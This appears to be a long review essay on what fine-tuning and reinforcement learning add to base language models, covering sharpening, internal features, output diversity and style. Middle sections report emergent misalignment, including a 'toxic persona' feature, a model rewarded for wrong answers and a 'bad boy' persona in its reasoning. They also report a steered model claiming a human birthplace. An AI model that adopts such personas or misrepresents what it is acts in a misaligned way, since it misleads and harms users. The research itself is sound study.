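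A base model varies its answers more than a tuned one, so lucky answers could make it look equally capable when it isn't. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in a sample of the base models' successful attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, whose work Oh and colleagues cite, argue that judging only final answers gives too much credit and that correct reasoning should count. They find that, by that standard, reinforcement learning does encourage better reasoning.

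Oh and colleagues chose agent tasks partly to avoid this problem, since a model has to carry out the right actions and not just give a number. That makes luck less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that picks almost at random from a good page of search results will sometimes buy the right product, and a bad plan occasionally works on slippery ice. The researchers could test for luck by rerunning the suspect successes from their halfway points. A model that succeeded through skill should succeed again fairly often.

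A success at large *k* is also useful only to someone who can reliably check the answers. If nobody knows the answer to a maths problem, 128 different numbers are little help, even if one is right. Here the tuned model's greater accuracy on the first attempt may be more useful than the base model's wider coverage.

Repeated failures are also ambiguous, because by the same 95% bound as before, a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%. The tuned Gemma may therefore be able to solve some of the WebShop tasks it never solved in testing. Likewise, whenever training is claimed to have made an unsolvable problem solvable, the model may already have been able to solve it occasionally before training.

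Chance could account for some of the 226 problems newly solved after curriculum training. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has about a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it does, it will probably solve the problem in another 256 attempts, even without any training. The drop in the total from 538 to 350 is better evidence of a real change, because chance should add about as many problems as it removes. Testing the untrained models twice would show how many new solutions to expect without training.

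No finite number of attempts can prove that a base model lacked a solution. But if training raises a solution's frequency from one in a million attempts to one in two, the solution becomes usable. Researchers may call this sharpening or a new ability, so it is more useful to report how much the probability changed and what the training needed to change it.

### Base coverage and the human level

A model can exceed its base model's coverage without exceeding the human level. The tasks in these experiments include buying a product that fits a description, pushing a box onto a square and rotating a string of digits. An ordinary adult can do all of them. The AIME problems are hard for most people, but people wrote them and strong students solve them.

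A model can also rise above the human level without going beyond its base model's coverage. In the three-answer example, fine-tuning did this by making the rare better-than-expert answer the usual one. Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing solutions therefore implies that the outcome depends heavily on what the base model already contains, not that the model will stay at the human level.

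The checker also limits which answers training can reward. A program that compares answers with a key can reward only solutions to problems that someone has already solved, although the model may apply what it learns to unsolved ones. A proof checker or a program that measures how fast code runs can reward a result that nobody has reached before. Research mathematics tests whether a model exceeds the human level much more directly than any of the benchmarks here, because the model can work on open problems and a program can check its formal proofs.

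## What changes inside the network

Repeated failures can't prove that a base model lacks an ability, so researchers also compare the network before and after tuning. They can check whether the tuned model still uses the base model's internal features, how small a change to the weights is enough to produce the tuned behaviour, and whether adjusting the base model's activations also produces it. These comparisons help show where an ability came from, but not whether it exceeds the human level.

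Many of these studies use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. These directions, called features, often represent something a person can name, such as sarcasm or a paragraph break. Researchers identify each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

### Features that survive tuning

Marks and colleagues cite several studies, and Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which autoencoders trained on a base model usually still worked well on the post-trained version. This suggests that post-training does not replace the network's concepts. Persona vectors also seem to be built from features learned in pre-training. The vector for "evil", for instance, breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which are active on examples of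 them in pre-training text.

Some of the reused features concern machines. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for computer-controlled video game characters are often active while an assistant talks to a user.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant persona among the other characters a model can play. They had three tuned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for the default assistant, with the models responding as themselves. The Assistant Axis, *v*, is the default assistant's average minus the average for the other roles, much as a persona vector is the difference between average activations with and without a trait.

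The roles differed most along a similar direction, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering a model away from the assistant made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When told to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

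To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and sampled 400 continuations at each steering strength. With the axis added, the models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and described a religious purpose less often. They also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

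This is good evidence of reuse, because a direction taken from the tuned network had a similar meaning in the base network. Another of their tests gives weaker evidence. They passed the tuned Gemma's role-play answers through the base Gemma and found almost the same main directions. Because the tuned model wrote those answers, the test shows that the base model can distinguish the roles in existing text. It doesn't show that the base model could play them equally well.

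Lu and colleagues also found that they could hold the assistant's character in place without lowering its test scores. They set a minimum level τ for the position of the activations *h* along the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, and corrected any that fell below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

The method leaves activations already above the minimum unchanged. At the best settings, it cut harmful responses to role-play tricks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose those settings partly for their good test scores, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit. Still, it suggests that some changes of character have little effect on ability.

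### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and recorded which features became more active. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

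The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over misalignment. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. In every subject tested, the change in this feature alone was enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the others. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

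Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. This fits the later finding that misaligned models differ in the kinds of bad behaviour they show. It also suggests that partly separate internal mechanisms control a model's morals and its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training drew on a character the network could already represent. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the reasoning of some of the trained models.

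### Tuning as a thin wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a network intact predates these studies. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what each network had learned. One network learned to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

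At a low learning rate, the network appeared to learn a shortcut for the new task, a small addition to its existing ability to count *a*. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. A higher learning rate changed the network more. When pre-training had included enough examples of counting *b*, fine-tuning could improve that skill instead of teaching the shortcut.

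The researchers also tried to remove an ability from a small model that wrote children's stories. After fine-tuning against plot twists, one version put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model whose pre-training had contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Twists removed by tuning | Twists absent from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
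| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model's faster start suggests that tuning had hidden its ability to write twists without deleting it. The second model took longer but caught up, so fine-tuning can also teach an ability that pre-training left out. These networks are far smaller than modern assistants. The results describe what fine-tuning tends to do when a useful ability is already present, and they don't establish a limit on what it can do.

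### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they tried to rebuild such models from their base models. They used a small autoencoder to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they learned a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

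The base model then solved maths problems with the thinking model running alongside it. When both predicted the same next token, the base model just continued. When they disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers added the matching direction to the base model. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (steered base − base) / (thinking − base)

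For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, average recovery was about 76%, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models fine-tuned on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, the average was about 11%. QwQ-32B, which was trained with both methods, recovered about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while copying another model's reasoning teaches it new ones.

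The evidence about reinforcement learning is fairly strong, since 15 directions can't store the answers to hundreds of maths problems. However, the base model had a lot of help from the thinking model, which checked every token and determined when to intervene. Knowing when to doubt a calculation can determine whether a problem gets solved. The base models may also have learned some of these steps from other models' reasoning rather than from people.

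The conclusion about copied reasoning is less certain. Low recovery shows that these directions couldn't reproduce the tuned model's performance, but the missing performance could come from an ability the model already had before tuning that a fixed direction can't activate. If the researchers are right, copying a stronger model's reasoning transfers more ability than copying its conversations, which taught earlier models to sound like ChatGPT without matching its accuracy.

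### Thirteen trained numbers

Another approach is to limit how much of the network training can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze the original weights and added a very small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the strongest components of *W*, and the *P* matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, which many matrices can share.

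Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and training on worked solutions reached 84%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions needs a larger correction to the network than training on right-or-wrong marks, because it has to fit many details that don't affect whether a solution is correct. Marking *k* attempts as right or wrong provides at most *k* bits of information, all of it about correctness. A small correction may have room for that information but not for the wording of thousands of solutions.

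The table shows average scores on six maths tests, including harder ones such as AIME, for this model and a version of Qwen specialised for maths. All the training here used reinforcement learning.

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

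Changing 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement from full training in the instruction-tuned model, but only 29% in the maths model, where changing even 100,000 numbers left a gap of 4.5 points. So a tiny change can produce much of the improvement, but how much depends on the starting model.

The rise from 76% to 91% may also exaggerate what the model learned. In the evaluation used for the harder tests, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and only 91.8% after fine-tuning with 13 trained numbers. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from adapting to the first test's set-up. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

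### Following the same features through training

Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, which makes it hard to follow one feature through training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and from every saved stage of reinforcement learning. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, and followed 12,288 features over 600 training steps. For each feature *f*, they measured the change in its average activity:

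Δ*f* = (average activity at the end) − (average activity at the start)

Most of the change was in about ten features and was concentrated near the output, where the largest shift was more than four times as big as in the early layers. The features that became more active mostly marked arithmetic symbols, new paragraphs, new steps and the edges of formulas. Those that became less active included features for the people, objects and units in a problem.

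Du and colleagues then separated correct reasoning from correct presentation. Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and enclosed in a particular marker. In one problem about DVDs, the starting model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the marker, so it got no credit. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the marker. The table compares the trained model with the starting model steered with the features that training had strengthened.

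| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any format | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of the short training, and most of that effect was a change in presentation. The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but in this test it recovered the full gain.

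The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to test whether reinforcement learning had made any unsolvable problems solvable. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
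|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (pass@*k*) | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could therefore already solve all 29 problems, which makes this a clear case of sharpening. But the problems weren't a hard test, because a single random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time on average before any training. Problems that the base model failed in thousands of attempts would be more informative.

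Longer training did improve more than presentation. Progress in the main experiment had levelled off because the learning rate was shrinking on a schedule, so Du and colleagues continued from that point for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model, and 98.3% of answers had the marker. Formatting features had changed first, with about 86% of the total strengthening done within 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

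The researchers call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It is genuine in that better formatting can't explain it. But they didn't report a 64-sample test of the problems the longer training fixed, so those solutions could also have been within the starting model's coverage.

Adding a few worked examples to a base model's prompt seems to provide most of the gain from reinforcement learning on easier problems, but much less of it on harder ones. On GSM8K, the examples raised the model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. A better prompt might have closed some of that gap.

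Du and colleagues also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Switching them off in the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But turning the arithmetic features up in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the base model's. An ability can therefore depend on features the base model already has even if turning them up mostly fails to reproduce it, so whatever Venhoff's directions couldn't recover may not be new.

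### Why these methods may overstate reuse

Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers will mostly find the carried-over features. They call this a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

Some of the methods add to this bias. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data, so it was poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning had created. They expected their brief fine-tuning to leave the network's features much the same, and they note that longer training might require other tools. Du's shared autoencoder is an improvement because its training data included activations from the tuned models. But it left just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and new features could be in that half. The paper describes an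 artificial test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but reports no results from it.

Researchers have found some features that exist only after post-training, which made up less than 1% of the total in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. These features often concern refusals, false statements by the user, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Most of them seem to add to the assistant's character, but Marks and colleagues say there is no good way yet to judge how much new learning they represent.

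Counting features, or comparing lists of them before and after training, can also miss new ways of combining them. A chess grandmaster has the same six kinds of piece as a beginner but uses them better. Similarly, the small models that learned to combine two string operations through reinforcement learning may have needed a new procedure but no new concept.

### Small changes with large effects

Emergent misalignment shows that a small change to the weights can produce a large change in character, so a small weight change may not mean a small change in ability. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that reproduced emergent misalignment with changes as small as a rank-1 adapter, about the simplest correction possible, on a single weight matrix.

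The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning are also not necessarily the ones where a change helps most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning left the middle layers fairly stable, while the final layers were highly sensitive. But when they trained only the middle layers, one model did up to 10.2% better on GSM8K than with a standard adapter. The sensitivity of the final layers is therefore weak evidence that tuning mostly affects how a model phrases its output.

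As with program length in the work on task complexity, the 26 bytes in Morris's experiment therefore measure how much training had to add to that network, not how much its abilities could improve. A small change that made a language model check every step of its work might greatly improve its answers.

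## How human-like tuned models remain

If fine-tuning only selects among a base model's human-like responses, a tuned model should produce a narrower range of text, but each piece should still look like something a person might have written. Researchers can test both predictions on the model's output. The range usually does narrow, but tuned models' writing also differs measurably from human writing, often more than their base models' writing does.

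### Less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. One had learned from example summaries, and the other had then gone through preference tuning. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the researchers measured variety in three ways. They counted distinct words and phrases of up to five words, with a correction for length. They turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

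diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Finally, another model was used to judge how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another.

Preference tuning greatly reduced variety on the first two measures but made no meaningful difference on the third. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but to a much smaller degree. Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect in models tuned to follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

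A stronger KL penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but in tests variety fell further. This isn't what the formula for the optimum implies, so some of the loss of variety probably comes from how training works in practice, as it seemed to in the experiments on the sharpening tax.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models gave 7 far too often. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were much closer to uniform.

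They then asked for ten random numbers at once. A truly random list usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's lists most often had none.

West and Potts also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In the hiding game, the model chose one of seven places and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

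| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference tuning | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Instruction tuning alone reduced performance less than the fuller recipes did. The lower performance doesn't make the tuned models less human, because people also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people do. The base model may do better because its training text includes dice rolls, lottery results and computer output as well as numbers that people made up.

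A small poetry contest suggests why preference tuning might discard originality. People compared poems by the base model and two tuned versions on four topics. They judged the base model's poem the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall on only one. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If raters don't reward originality, preference tuning won't either. But four topics are weak evidence, and the base model's poems typically ranked in the lower half for preference, so some of their extra variety came from bad writing.

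### Different models, similar answers

Models from different companies also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen produced the same sentence.

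Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The models may have learned from similar text or from one another's output, or their developers may have tuned them towards similar goals. Shared goals can have this effect. In *Open Character Training*, training three models on the same constitution made their personalities much more alike.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request will always score higher because they share a topic and a format. From the original study's data, the researchers picked out pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original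 study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was some convergence, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

Its best-known example was the request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models could be using a human cliché about as often as people do, or far more often. Finding out which requires human answers for comparison. The researchers began collecting some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

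They also found that a prompt can restore some variety. They told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery and measured how many independent directions its answers' embeddings varied in. This number, called the effective rank, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. At least some of the missing variety was therefore still available, though much of what the prompt restored may have been variety in wording.

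### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual texts still look human. They gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of English texts, including news stories, fiction, podcast transcripts and academic articles, and had each model write about 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the models' text with the author's next 500 words by counting 66 features of grammar and word use, such as the passive voice and hedges like "almost".

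The two base models, both versions of Llama 3, used most features at rates close to the human ones, but the four tuned models didn't. GPT-4o used participial clauses (as in "Smiling at the crowd, she left the stage") 5.3 times as often as the human authors, and nouns built from verbs or adjectives (such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The tuned Llama models also leaned towards a dense style full of nouns. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

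The differences in vocabulary were greater. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models overused odd words too, but often because they got stuck repeating them. The smaller one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

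A simple classifier that added up evidence from the separate features could tell human text from a tuned model's more than 90% of the time, but from a base model's only about 75%. A classifier that also considered combinations of features did better on the base models, so the base models weren't perfect imitators either. Because Llama's base and tuned versions share their pre-training, post-training is the likely source of most of the difference between them, but Reinhart and colleagues couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible.

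Measuring style requires some caution because a person's writing varies from one passage to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the difference between a model's text and a person's by the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human writing. It also treats text that varies much less than human writing as a failed imitation, even if its average matches.

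Other comparisons with people find a similar style but do not include a base model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote on their own, and a third more adjectives. Even when making minimal edits to existing essays, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People's own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

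Models can use a more varied vocabulary than people within a single text but a less varied one across many texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a larger stock of words and phrases than models do across a whole collection. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* measures lexical diversity within each text, and in one group of texts the models scored about twice as high as people. Both results are possible if a model uses many different words in each story but repeats some of them, such as "tapestry", in every story.

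Asking a model to write in a particular person's style doesn't fully remove its own style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models on writing reviews in the style of individual reviewers. On a map of writing style, each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster.

### Predicting what people choose

A model could write in an odd style and still understand people well. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. Each model received the rules and the history of the game so far. The researchers then read off the probability it assigned to each possible decision and rescaled these to sum to 1. For a choice between accepting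 and rejecting an offer, this gives

*p*(accept) = P("accept") / (P("accept") + P("reject"))

Across the four kinds of game, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with what people did than the tuned model's in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model also usually did better when both versions received the same prompt format. In bargaining and negotiation, when the models were explicitly asked to predict what a human would do, the base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons.

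The result reversed in simpler situations. Tuned models won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think tuning pushes a model's predictions towards what people approve of or theory recommends. That helps when people behave sensibly, but after several rounds they may hold grudges, return favours or stop trusting a seller who has lied to them. The win counts don't show how large the differences were, but the pattern was consistent across 23 model families, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

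*SimBench* (2025) finds a related pattern in how well models reproduce the spread of people's answers to a question. It measures disagreement by normalised entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *m*

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i* and *m* is the number of options. *H* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the options are equally popular. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning improved predictions when people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an *H* of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly a 76–24 split. Tuning seems to make a model better at finding the majority's answer and worse at representing the minority.

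Fine-tuning can also train a model to imitate human behaviour directly. In 2025, Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on the choices people made in psychology experiments. It was trained to match whatever participants did, including their mistakes, so the ceiling argument applies to it much as it does to a base model.

*SimBench* reports that specialist cognitive tuning, the kind used for Centaur, preserved the base model's ability to represent divided opinions but scored lower overall than ordinary instruction tuning (8.54 against 16.56). Training on behaviour in experiments therefore doesn't guarantee the best predictions of people's answers in general, perhaps because many survey questions are unlike laboratory tasks.

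### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can change the language a model reasons in. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained this way directly from a base model, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to read. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language and found that the reward slightly lowered performance. In the same year, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" where their usual meanings made little sense.

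When a program scores only the final answer, the wording of the steps affects the reward only if it affects that answer. But the lack of pressure towards ordinary language doesn't by itself explain why the wording drifts. At the optimum under a KL penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep their original relative frequencies, so a useless change of wording should not spread. Either the new wording helps the model a little, or training reinforces it because it happened to appear in successful attempts. DeepSeek's small loss of performance fits the first explanation, but it could also be a side effect of training on two rewards at once.

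### Exaggerated or inhuman

On one reading of this evidence, tuning exaggerates habits people already have. Preference tuning magnifies tastes that raters share, so a flourish most of them like only slightly could become common in a model's writing, even though no rater asked for it in every document. The preference for 7 and perhaps the river metaphor also fit this reading.

On the other reading, tuned models have a style no person has. People write "tapestry" and "palpable", but seldom in a news report or an academic article. A human author asked to continue a podcast transcript wouldn't normally switch to dense, formal prose. The strange uses of words in o3's reasoning are even harder to trace to any human habit.

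For ordinary prose, the two readings are compatible, because exaggerating many human habits at once can produce a combination that nobody has. Suppose a tuned model's passage is more extreme than nine in ten human passages on each of six features. If the features were independent, only one human passage in a million would be as extreme on all six. Features of real writing tend to occur together, so the true proportion would be higher. Researchers could measure it by searching a large collection of human writing for passages as extreme as the model's on all six features. If they found almost none, the claim that tuning only selects among human-like responses would be wrong about style, even if it were right about ability.

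Writing unlike any person's is not evidence that a model has superhuman abilities. The base Llama that repeated "Deborah" 308 times produced output that very few people would, as did the tuned teacher that learned to say nothing. The tuned models that overuse participial clauses are easier to beat at rock paper scissors than their base model. A model can also be more capable without being less human-like. The Diplomacy agent that searched one turn ahead scored far better than a human-imitating model while predicting human moves just as well. Similarly, a model could use ordinary textbook prose to write a proof that no mathematician had found.

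## Comparisons with human experts

Researchers have compared the work of tuned models with people's in summarization, literary prose, political persuasion and mathematics. The people ranged from forum users to debating champions, and most of the studies lack a control that would show what the tuning contributed.

### Summaries of forum posts

In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They fine-tuned models to predict those summaries, then preference-tuned some of the models on tens of thousands of human choices between summaries. Hired labellers compared summaries from both the imitation-trained and the preference-tuned models with the ones the posters had written.

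The labellers preferred the imitation-trained model's summary to the poster's 43% of the time, and the preference-tuned model's 61% of the time, although the preference-tuned model was only a tenth of the size. The ceiling argument implies a figure roughly like the first, since a perfect imitator of the posters would win half the comparisons. Both models had learned from the same summaries, and the imitator was larger, so preference tuning probably caused the improvement. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, a larger preference-tuned model still won about 65% of the time.

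But forum users summarising their own posts are not experts. One poster, nervous about a first date at the beach, wrote a summary that left out when the date was and how the pair would get there. The tuned model's summary included both. Most of the model's advantage came from covering more of the post, which a careful person could also have done. The labellers gave the posters' summaries top marks only 23% of the time, against 45% for the larger tuned model.

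Professionally published summaries can be a low standard too. On a set of news articles, the labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. A model trained only to imitate such summaries also beat them when sampled at low temperature.

Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries to train the imitation model. Their experiment therefore shows that preference tuning beats imitating ordinary posters, but leaves open whether imitating good editors would have worked as well.

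The labellers' preferences were a fair measure of quality here, because the researchers had defined a good summary and trained the labellers to apply the definition. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The reward model was less reliable, and optimising too hard for its score made the summaries worse, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's later experiment with artificial judges.

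### Writing in the style of a prize-winning author

A more recent study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They had no time limit and received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

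GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to recreate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human excerpt and a model's without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

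The table shows the approximate percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the model's excerpt. The figures for prompted models were converted from the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers: better written | 27 | 58 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
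| General readers: better written | 57 | 70 |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both questions, though the 58% for quality has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%.

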